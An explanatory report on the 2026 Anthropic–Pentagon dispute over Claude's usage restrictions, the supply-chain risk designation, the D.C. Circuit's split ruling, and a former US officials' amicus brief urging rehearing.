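# The Former US Officials' Brief Asking the D.C. Circuit to Rehear Anthropic's Case Against the Pentagon

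## What is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon about?

Anthropic is an American AI company whose main product is Claude, a large language model. Claude is a program trained on large amounts of text that can write, analyze, code and carry out tasks for users. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War) began using Claude in 2024. In early 2026 the two disagreed over a contract term. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that buying or using a supplier's products endangers national security. Anthropic sued in two courts and won in one and lost in the other. On October 20, 2026, 17 former national security officials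 urged the court that ruled against Anthropic to rehear the case.

### The contract and the two restrictions

The most detailed public account of the dispute is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. The order begins with a long statement of facts, nearly all of which both sides accept.

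Claude reached the military mostly through other companies. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic worked with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and Amazon's cloud division, and that Claude became the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) on classified government networks. From March 2025 the Pentagon used "Claude Gov", a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

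Anthropic's restrictions were in force all that time. The company attaches a usage policy to its models, and the one for Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but never mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Judges later disagreed about how much practical force such a policy has. The California court treated it as a purely contractual limit, since Anthropic cannot see how the military uses a deployed model and cannot alter it or shut it down. The appeals judges who sided with the Pentagon reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training the model before delivery to refuse certain tasks, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports.

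The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Other suppliers faced the same demand. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

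Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two restrictions on different grounds. On weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) stresses that an error could kill American service members or civilians. On surveillance, he argued that the law has gaps because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that legislators never had in mind, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule them out.

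Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who replied in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no military operation the restrictions had obstructed. If both men were right, the dispute was mostly about authority rather than any operation then under consideration. The two sides disagreed over whether a supplier may reserve a right to refuse, or whether the law alone limits what the military does with a tool it has bought.

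Two episodes made the Pentagon's worry more concrete, though the parties describe both differently. The journalist Reed Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, posed a hypothetical to Amodei in early December 2025. Michael asked whether the ban on autonomous weapons would be an obstacle if hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called that "patently false" and said every draft it had offered permitted missile defense. Michael later gave much the same account as the administration's sources in a declaration to the California court about a December 4 meeting.

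The other episode came in January, after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played in the operation. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and alerted the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed any concern. The court record describes what appears to be the same incident, without naming the operation. It is undisputed in that record that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the break, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

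A senior Pentagon official summed up the department's position for Albergotti: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." This objection has some merit even if Anthropic's account is accurate, because a contract with two exceptions can lead to arguments about where the exceptions begin, and a commander may not have time for them. It is less clear why the Pentagon needed to do more than find another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the handover if it chose one.

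### The ultimatum and the announcements of February 27

Hegseth and Amodei met in person on February 24, 2026. By the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but added that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the "all lawful uses" term by 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other federal agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. The two threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second implies that the military cannot do without it.

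Amodei responded publicly on February 26. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had passed, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also said that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The company was to keep serving the Pentagon itself for up to six months.

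The legal designation came the week after that post. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4 in a letter dated March 3. Press accounts often treat the post itself as the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) appeared the same day as the post, and Vincent also dates the official designation to February. The delay is important to the former officials' argument that the Pentagon announced the penalty first and assembled its reasons afterwards.

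### What a designation forbids

Read literally, Hegseth's post would have affected business far outside defense. Amazon's cloud division, which provides Claude to classified users and holds a large stake in Anthropic, would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military under a ban on any commercial activity. Anthropic immediately responded that Hegseth had no legal power to impose such a ban, and that a designation could cover only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts.

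The formal orders are much closer to Anthropic's reading than to the post. In a March court filing quoted in Anthropic's brief, the Pentagon said the orders bar Anthropic from providing products or services to the department, and bar the department's contractors from using Anthropic's products while working on department contracts. A memorandum that the California court dates to March 5 (Anthropic's brief has March 6) ordered Pentagon offices to remove the products from all their systems and networks within 180 days and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts. The Pentagon also cancelled the $200 million agreement. The California court held in August that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the ban on all commercial dealings.

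A designation excludes a company from defense work. It is not a fine or a criminal finding, and it does not take the product off the market. A company that builds aircraft for the Air Force, for example, may still use Claude to serve its civilian customers. Vincent writes that the label "functionally bars" contractors from doing commercial business with Anthropic. That description fits the February post better than the March orders.

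The word "functionally" still has some merit. A legal summary in the National Law Review notes that the standard contract clause prohibits use "as part of the performance of the contract", and that it is unclear where performance ends. A contractor might run its payroll or hiring through a tool built on Claude, or license company-wide software that includes Claude, and the same employees may do both defense and civilian work. Some firms may find it simpler to drop Anthropic altogether. A Pentagon designation can also prompt a federal interagency council to consider excluding a supplier from the whole government.

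### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth made two designations at the same time, under two different laws.

One is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), specifically 41 U.S.C. § 4713. This section applies to "covered articles", which are information technology, cloud computing, telecommunications equipment, and hardware, software or services that contain information technology. Once the head of an agency makes the required findings, the agency can take four kinds of action. It can exclude a supplier that fails to meet requirements meant to reduce supply-chain risk, or one that rates poorly on that risk when it bids. It can also rule that the supplier is not a "responsible source" for government contracts, or order a contractor to keep the supplier out of its subcontracts. Hegseth invoked all four against all of Anthropic's covered products.

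The other law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), is narrower, and only the Pentagon can use it. It grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It covers national security systems, such as those for intelligence, commanding forces and weapons, and technology bought to be included in them. It does not let the Pentagon keep a company out of other agencies.

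The laws also define supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. FASCSA covers threats from "any person", and its list of acts ends with "otherwise manipulate". The two courts reached opposite results on nearly the same facts partly because of these differences.

Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits because Congress sends challenges under FASCSA to a different court from its other claims. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review procedures* for FASCSA, a supplier has 60 days to challenge an exclusion, and only the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (D.C. Circuit) can hear the challenge, subject to Supreme Court review. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), on the law blog Dorf on Law, explains that an appeals court generally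 cannot hear other federal claims that have not first gone through a trial court. Anthropic therefore filed two suits, both on March 9, 2026. It challenged the Section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and Trump's order to the agencies in the federal trial court in Northern California. Its petition for review in the D.C. Circuit challenged the FASCSA designation. Such a petition asks an appeals court to examine a government agency's decision without a trial beforehand.

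On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and struck down the Section 3252 designation. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1. Because the two designations rest on different laws, the California ruling does not overturn the FASCSA designation, and the Pentagon may still exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' defense work.

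A panel of three judges made the September decision, with Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority and Karen LeCraft Henderson in dissent. Federal appeals courts normally hear cases in panels of three, and the losing side can ask for rehearing en banc, in which all the court's active judges decide the case again. Courts seldom agree to it. In Federal News Network's *New legal questions arise over ‘interested party’ status in bid protests* (2025), the contracts lawyer Dan Ramish called it "a very unusual procedure" when discussing a procurement case that 11 judges of another appeals court had taken up. Anthropic petitioned on October 13 for a rehearing by either the panel or the full court. On November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse. It argued that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic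 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

The former officials' filing is an amicus brief, in which someone who is not a party to a case offers the court arguments and experience. Judges are free to ignore such briefs. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's rehearing petition, 15 amicus briefs had been filed in the case before the officials filed theirs.

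## What does the former officials' brief say, and how much weight does it carry?

The former officials submitted their 26-page brief a week after Anthropic petitioned for rehearing. Vincent names Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan among the 17 signers, and MeriTalk adds Wendy Sherman and Suzanne Spaulding. The signers say they have "decades of combined experience" in government purchasing, supply-chain security and the protection of American technology.

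### The signers

Haines oversaw all US intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence from 2021 to 2025, according to a list of former officials at Just Security (2025). Sullivan was President Joe Biden's national security adviser during the same years, and Rice did that job for President Barack Obama from 2013 to 2017. Sherman was the second-ranking official at the State Department under Biden. Spaulding, an under secretary of homeland security under Obama, was responsible for protecting civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

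Vincent calls the group bipartisan, and the brief says many signers held senior roles "in both Republican and Democratic administrations". The five people whom Vincent and MeriTalk name are weak evidence for either description, because all five reached their highest offices under Democratic presidents. Haines was earlier a State Department lawyer under President George W. Bush, but that was a career job, the kind people keep when a new president takes office. The briefs that a similar group filed in the spring offer better evidence of Republican involvement.

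### The argument in five steps

As Vincent and MeriTalk report it, the officials' case runs as follows.

1. The designation was pretextual, meaning that the Pentagon's stated reason was not its real one. Hegseth announced the penalty on social media before the department had done the formal work. The officials call "conclusion first and justification later" the hallmark of pretext.
2. The Pentagon skipped the required process. In a legitimate determination, the officials argue, an agency identifies a specific threat, assesses the possible consequences, considers alternatives and documents its reasoning, all before it acts.
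3. The designation punished speech. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and the officials take this as evidence that he was reacting to the company's views, which the First Amendment protects.
4. Excluding Anthropic harms national security. It limits the government's access to advanced AI while the United States competes with China, and it discourages other developers from building in safeguards. The officials point out that the Pentagon is still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities.
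5. The panel's ruling exposes every defense contractor to the same treatment, since Congress gave the D.C. Circuit alone the power to review these designations.

The claims about pretext, process and speech are legal grounds for setting the designation aside, and each could succeed without the others. If the Pentagon skipped a required step, it could have broken the law even if it sincerely feared Claude. Completing every step would not rule out that it acted to punish a critic.

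A court cannot strike down a designation merely for being unwise, so the brief's argument about harm to national security seems to address the judges' reluctance to interfere with the military. The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes their concern about "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". If the designation weakens the military, as the officials believe, that concern is a much weaker reason to hold back. The claim about all contractors has a procedural purpose. The full court rehears few cases, so the officials have to show that this one matters to more than one company.

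The officials also address the merits of the two restrictions, writing that a lawful process would have weighed the risks of the capabilities Anthropic refused to provide. In their view, the Pentagon has never explained why it should have the means for mass domestic surveillance or how it could use them lawfully. They say it also hasn't explained how lethal autonomous weapons fit with the US commitment to keep military AI within international law. The Pentagon partly answered this in February, when its spokesman said it wanted neither capability and so gave it less reason to justify them. But if the Pentagon does not want them, it is harder to explain why Anthropic's refusal to supply them was a danger.

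### The earlier briefs

The panel already knew most of this argument. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Farella Files Amicus Briefs Defending Anthropic*, the firm and a Yale Law School clinic filed two briefs in March for a group of former senior national security officials. The first went to the trial court in California on March 13. The second went to the D.C. Circuit on March 16, in support of Anthropic's emergency request to suspend the designation, and the lawyers filed a corrected version the next day. On April 22 the "Former Senior National Security Government Officials" filed again in the D.C. Circuit, this time on the case as a whole. The Clearinghouse's docket lists the March filing at 6,132 words and the April one at 6,490.

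The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists the group's lawyers at the front. The first is Harold Hongju Koh, a Yale professor who was the State Department's chief lawyer under Obama.

Many of the spring signers were Republicans. Some were members of the Society for the Rule of Law, which grew out of a 2018 group of conservative lawyers critical of President Trump. The society's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) lists seven members who joined the March filing in California: Alan Raul, Peter Keisler, Stuart Gerson, Donald Ayer, Nuala O'Connor, Nicholas Rostow and Paul Rosenzweig. Its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War, D.C. Circuit* (2026) lists the same seven for April, plus John Bellinger. Keisler was acting attorney general under George W. Bush, and Bellinger was the State Department's legal adviser in the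 same administration. Ayer was deputy attorney general under George H. W. Bush. Gerson ran the Justice Department's civil division from 1989 to 1993 and was acting attorney general in the first weeks of the Clinton administration.

It is less certain that any of these eight signed again in October. None of them is among the five signers named in news reports, but those reports leave out 12 others. Two details suggest some overlap but do not establish it. MLex's *Former national security officials say Anthropic risk designation 'pretextual'* (2026) describes the April group as former senior national security officials, diplomats, intelligence professionals and subject-matter experts, and Vincent describes the October group in almost the same terms. The October signers also list the Office of Management and Budget among the places where they worked, and Raul was once its general counsel. "Bipartisan"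 accurately describes the spring group and probably the October one, but it refers to the signers' careers, and lawyers from an organization critical of Trump do not represent Republican opinion about this administration.

The arguments overlap much more clearly. In March the officials accused the Pentagon of a "sentence first, verdict afterwards" approach, which is the same as the October argument about pretext. They also argued that the designation was retaliation for speech and undermined national security. In April they wrote that the Pentagon had not met the law's conditions, followed its procedures or considered the policy tradeoffs, which is similar to the October argument about process.

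In the spring, the officials argued that the designation violated the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. Neither news account of the October brief mentions this argument. Courts have usually read the ban as a limit on legislatures, so the argument was always hard to make against a cabinet secretary. The October brief also has some new material. The officials could now cite the California judgment of August 27 and attack the panel's ruling and its consequences for other companies.

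The October brief is mostly repetition for Judges Katsas, Rao and Henderson. The officials most need to persuade the court's other active judges, who took no part in the panel's decision.

### Other briefs, and whether Panetta's was separate

Foretek (2026) reports that Leon Panetta, "ex-national security officials" and a group of Catholic theologians all urged the full court on October 20 to rehear the case. Panetta ran the CIA and then the Pentagon under Obama.

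Panetta's brief was almost certainly separate. In April he filed jointly with the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organization, and used different lawyers from Koh's group. The court's opinion lists the two briefs separately, and Foretek's report on the October filings also mentions Panetta apart from the former officials. Vincent does not name him among the prominent signers of the 17-person brief, which would be strange if he had signed it, since he is a former secretary of defense and the dispute is with the Pentagon.

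A third set of former officials had taken part before the panel ruled. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) describes a filing in the California case by nearly two dozen former high-ranking military personnel, including former secretaries of the Navy and Air Force. They warned that the designation could damage the partnerships through which the military gets its best technology. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed in the D.C. Circuit.

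The theologians' concerns were moral. In California they had argued that it is reasonable to set clear limits on technology that can violate "life, dignity, and freedom".

Anthropic's petition counted 15 earlier amicus briefs, all supporting Anthropic. The government had one, by a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, and still won. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank filed against rehearing.

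### The rules for such briefs

Rule 29(b) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure covers amicus briefs filed while a court is deciding whether to rehear a case, unless the court has set its own terms. The federal government and the states may file freely. Anyone else must ask the court for permission and explain why the brief would be useful and relevant. Briefs are limited to 2,600 words. Supporters of a petition have seven days after it is filed to submit a brief, and the officials submitted theirs on the seventh day.

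If the October brief kept to that limit, it is at most about two-fifths as long as the April one, and much of its 26 pages would be the cover, tables, certificates and list of signers. A brief that short has little room for evidence about how supply-chain reviews work in practice, the subject on which former officials can tell a court the most.

Courts usually accept amicus briefs, so permission to file doesn't show that the judges found a brief persuasive. On April 8 the panel granted eight requests to take part as amici, including the former officials' request. It later rejected a one-page brief from an individual and a late one from a group called the Human Flag Association.

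Judges disagree about the value of amicus briefs. Richard Posner, then a judge on the federal appeals court in Chicago, complained in 1997 that most of them come from a party's allies and duplicate that party's arguments. Samuel Alito, as an appeals judge in 2002, favored accepting them more freely because judges can easily ignore an unhelpful brief but lose something if they shut out a good one. The officials' brief is open to Posner's complaint, since Anthropic had already made the arguments about pretext, process and speech. But the officials can add an account of how the government normally carries out such reviews.

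### When former officials' views have mattered

In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court considered whether the University of Michigan's law school could consider race in admissions. Retired officers and former defense officials, including three former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, filed a brief arguing that national security required a racially diverse officer corps, and that the military could not build one without considering race at its academies and in its officer training programs. Several justices asked about the brief at oral argument, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor quoted it in her majority opinion, which upheld the law school's policy 5–4.

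Such views do not always prevail, however. Former military leaders again filed in support of race-conscious admissions in the Harvard and University of North Carolina cases, but the Court ended the policy at both schools in 2023. The majority did not accept the argument for civilian universities, and it declined to decide the question for the military academies.

*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) is less encouraging for Anthropic. President Trump had cited national security in restricting entry to the United States from several countries, most of them majority-Muslim. A large group of former national security officials told the Supreme Court that the policy did nothing for security and did serious harm. Koh was their lawyer, and Bellinger was among the signers. The Court upheld the restrictions 5–4. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the justices could not replace the executive's predictive judgments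 on such matters with their own. Justice Sonia Sotomayor cited the former officials at some length in her dissent.

I think the difference between the two cases matters more than the eminence of the signers.

The retired officers in *Grutter* described how the military recruits its leaders, and the government did not dispute their account. The former officials in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) asked the justices to trust their assessment of a threat over the sitting president's. The brief for Anthropic resembles the *Grutter* brief when it describes how agencies normally assess a supplier, but its claim that excluding Claude weakens the country faces the objection that defeated the officials in *Trump v. Hawaii*.

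The law is also more favorable to Anthropic than it was to the challengers in *Trump v. Hawaii*. The immigration statute in that case gave the president very broad discretion, but FASCSA requires an agency head to find in writing that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Judges can check whether the agency made those findings, and whether the record supports them, without estimating the threat themselves.

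### What studies of amicus briefs have found

Most research on amicus briefs concerns the Supreme Court. *Organized Interests and Agenda Setting in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Caldeira and Wright, 1988) studied the stage at which the justices choose their cases, which is the closest parallel to a petition for rehearing. It found that the Court was considerably more likely to take a case when amici had urged it to. Briefs opposing review were also associated with a higher chance of review, presumably because they too showed that the case was important. By that reasoning, the October briefs may help mainly by showing that many people care about the outcome.

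*The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill, 2000) examined 50 years of the Court's decisions. A side with one or two supporting briefs was somewhat more likely to win when its opponent had none, but larger advantages were not associated with more success. Briefs the justices cited were no more likely to be on the winning side than those they didn't cite. So although O'Connor's quotation from the officers' brief in *Grutter* shows that she found it useful, it doesn't show that the brief changed her vote.

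*Friends of the Circuits* (Collins and Martinek, 2010) found that amicus briefs in the federal appeals courts improved the chances of the side bringing the appeal but did not help the side defending the earlier decision. Anthropic is the challenger, so the finding is mildly encouraging for it. All three studies rely on correlations, though, and important cases attract both briefs and attention from judges. None measures the effect of briefs from former security officials or of briefs filed at the rehearing stage.

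### What former officials may not know

The signers are all former officials, so their knowledge may be out of date. Haines and Sullivan had access to the most sensitive intelligence until January 2025, but the argument over Claude's contract didn't begin until that fall. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to end Sullivan's access to classified information. Hegseth may know things about how the military uses Claude that the signers don't. Spaulding left her post in January 2017, almost two years before Congress passed FASCSA. The signers also have no close precedent to draw on, because as of September 2026 Anthropic was the only American company ever to have received a supply-chain risk designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

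The signers' lack of current knowledge matters little for the arguments about pretext and process, because the date of Hegseth's post, the date of his formal determination and the requirements of the statute are all public. The panel majority's reasons are public too. The majority relied on Anthropic's practice of building restrictions into Claude, on occasions when those restrictions had stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and on the dispute over an overseas military operation. The lack of current knowledge is a bigger problem for the claim about national security, because the signers can only estimate how much the Pentagon now needs Claude and how quickly it could replace it.

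Politics is the other reason for caution. In the March brief in California, the officials described the designation as part of a "concerted campaign" of retaliation by the second Trump administration, a much broader accusation than one about procurement. Joshua Geltzer, one of Anthropic's lawyers in the D.C. Circuit, also has a professional tie to Sullivan. He was legal adviser to the National Security Council under Biden, when Sullivan led its staff. Rule 29 requires most amici to disclose whether a party's lawyer wrote any of their brief or a party helped pay for it, but not to disclose past working relationships or political views.

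The officials' defenders can reply that a political motive does not make an argument wrong, and that judges can check most of the brief's argument against the record. Republicans also signed in the spring, which makes the whole effort harder to dismiss as Democratic, though several of them were already critics of Trump.

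## What did the appeals court decide?

In the September 25 majority opinion, Judge Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its information systems posed a risk that the statute covers. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claims that the Pentagon had denied it due process and punished it for its speech. Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the statute did not authorize the designation, so she did not reach the free speech claim, as law professor Eugene Volokh points out in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

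Some published accounts get her position wrong. A Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary says she argued that Anthropic fell within the definition of a supply-chain risk, when she argued that it did not. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on a conservative site, repeats a Bloomberg Law passage that wrongly credits her with the majority opinion.

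### The April order and the May argument

In March, Anthropic had asked the same three judges to suspend the designation until they could decide the case. All three refused on April 8. In ruling on such a request, judges weigh the applicant's chance of winning, the irreparable harm it faces in the meantime, the harm a suspension would do to others, and the public interest.

The judges did so without considering whether the designation was lawful. "We do not broach the merits at this time," they wrote, as quoted in Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*. They accepted that Anthropic faced some irreparable harm. Federal agencies had ended contracts, business customers were leaving, and the company projected billions in lost revenue that it could not recover from the government as damages even if it won. But they thought that, during a war, the government's interests outweighed that harm.

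The judges described the legal questions as novel and difficult, according to the long extract from their order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), and they put the case on a fast schedule. They also asked the two sides specific questions, including whether Anthropic can affect its models before or after it delivers them, which became the subject of much of the later argument about the facts. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, overstated the result when he called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", a comment reported by Fox News.

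Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May 19 hearing, Henderson told Anthropic's lawyer that "for the life of me" she saw no evidence of maliciousness, and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the model the Pentagon was using or the one it would need three months later, because AI would be totally different by then. He and Rao also raised the Pentagon's concern that Claude is opaque. Nobody can tell from a large language model's internal workings what it will do in every situation, so a buyer has to rely on testing and the developer's word. The headline of Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* correctly predicted the result.

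President George H. W. Bush nominated Henderson, and President Trump nominated Katsas and Rao. Hostility to Hegseth does not explain Henderson's dissent. Earlier in May, she sat on a different panel in a dispute between Hegseth and Senator Mark Kelly over Kelly's statement that people can refuse illegal orders. She was the only judge on that panel to show sympathy for the government's arguments about Kelly's intentions, according to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*.

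### The definition

The judges disagreed about one long sentence in FASCSA, the definition of "supply chain risk". The opinion sets it out near the beginning. It has four parts:

- The person who acts may be "any person".
- The act is to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate".
- The thing acted on is a covered article at any stage of its life, including its design, manufacturing, installation, operation, maintenance and retirement.
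- The effect is to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the article's function, use or operation, or the information on it.

The sentence covers the risk of such an act, so the Pentagon does not have to wait until someone has done it.

A simple case would be a foreign intelligence service that slips code into a router at the factory so that the router copies military messages. The service is a person, it maliciously introduced an unwanted function during manufacturing, and the effect is surveillance.

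The statute is harder to apply to Claude. Anthropic is a "person", since that word in federal law normally includes companies. Training is part of a model's design, and a model that declines a request has in some sense denied its user something. But Anthropic did not sabotage Claude or maliciously introduce anything, so the designation depends on whether training a model to refuse certain requests amounts to "otherwise manipulat[ing]" it.

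### The majority's reading

Katsas relied on dictionary definitions of "manipulate" ("to skillfully arrange, operate, or control") and "deny" ("to decline to grant or allow"). Both appear in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association that opposes the ruling. Under these definitions, the sentence covers the risk that a supplier may control a product's design to disallow some of its uses.

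That definition fits fairly well what Anthropic does when it trains a model, and Katsas took much of his description from the company's own people. Anthropic has blocked Claude from certain tasks, such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of principles. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the court that this training makes Claude balance helpfulness against avoiding harm, and respect values such as privacy and political freedom. Amodei has described the aim as "a coherent, wholesome, and balanced psychology". Under this definition, a developer that deliberately gives its product a character is manipulating it. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called the manipulation a "certainty", not just a risk.

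Anthropic's main answer was that Congress had hostile acts in mind. It argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that the whole list requires a bad motive. According to the National Law Review, Katsas replied that "manipulate", which appears in both of the definition's lists of verbs, does not always imply one. He said he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they made no difference because the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

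Katsas found further support in the wording of Section 3252, which has "an adversary" where FASCSA has "any person", and "otherwise subvert" where FASCSA has "otherwise manipulate". Both of Section 3252's terms imply hostility. Courts usually presume that Congress means different things when it uses different words in two laws on the same subject, and Congress had the older Section 3252 as a model when it wrote FASCSA in 2018. The difference in wording also let the majority disagree with Anthropic without disagreeing with Judge Lin in California. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, because Section 3252 requires a bad motive and she could reasonably find that Anthropic had none.

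### Judge Henderson's reading

Henderson used *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), a familiar rule for interpreting lists. When a general phrase ends a list of specific items, courts often read the phrase to cover only similar things. A park sign that bans "cars, trucks, motorcycles and other vehicles" probably does not ban a child's tricycle, even though a tricycle is a vehicle.

She applied the same reasoning to "otherwise manipulate". The words before it include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so in her view it covers other underhanded acts that Congress did not try to list. She described them as "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon what its restrictions were and put them in its contracts, and the two sides then argued about them for months. She wrote that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and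 upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Henderson also concluded from the law's history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". Events at the time fit her account. In 2017 the government ordered agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company. In August 2018 Congress restricted federal purchases of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and it passed FASCSA that December. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

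This kind of history is limited evidence of what a law covers, because laws often reach beyond the problem that prompted them. In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the federal ban on sex discrimination at work covers harassment of one man by other men. Justice Antonin Scalia acknowledged that such harassment was surely not the main evil Congress had in mind, but thought the law's words covered it. Katsas could make the same argument about FASCSA if he is right about what its words mean.

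### Where each reading strains

The two readings lead to the same result for most real attacks. If Anthropic secretly trained Claude to give military planners slightly wrong answers, that would be sabotage, and all three judges would presumably call it a supply-chain risk. The readings differ if Anthropic says in its contract that Claude will not select targets for lethal weapons, and trains the model to refuse. On Katsas's reading this is manipulation, because Anthropic has controlled the design to disallow a use, while on Henderson's it is an openly stated feature of the product.

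The majority's reading gives the word "maliciously" no effect. Courts try to avoid interpretations that do this. Congress covered people who "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests that introducing one without malice is not enough. But on the majority's reading, a supplier who does so without malice has still arranged the product's design, and so falls under "otherwise manipulate" a few words later.

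Dictionaries also define "manipulate" as controlling something by artful or unfair means. A dictionary alone cannot show which sense Congress intended. The usual way to decide is to look at the surrounding words, and they favor Henderson's reading.

The definition is also too broad, since engineers routinely "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" a product's design. A password screen, for example, is an arrangement that denies use to anyone without the password. The majority can answer that the definition is only the first requirement, and that an agency head must also find an exclusion necessary to protect national security. That answer is reasonable, but it means that almost the only limits on the law are findings that the agency head makes and judges review with deference.

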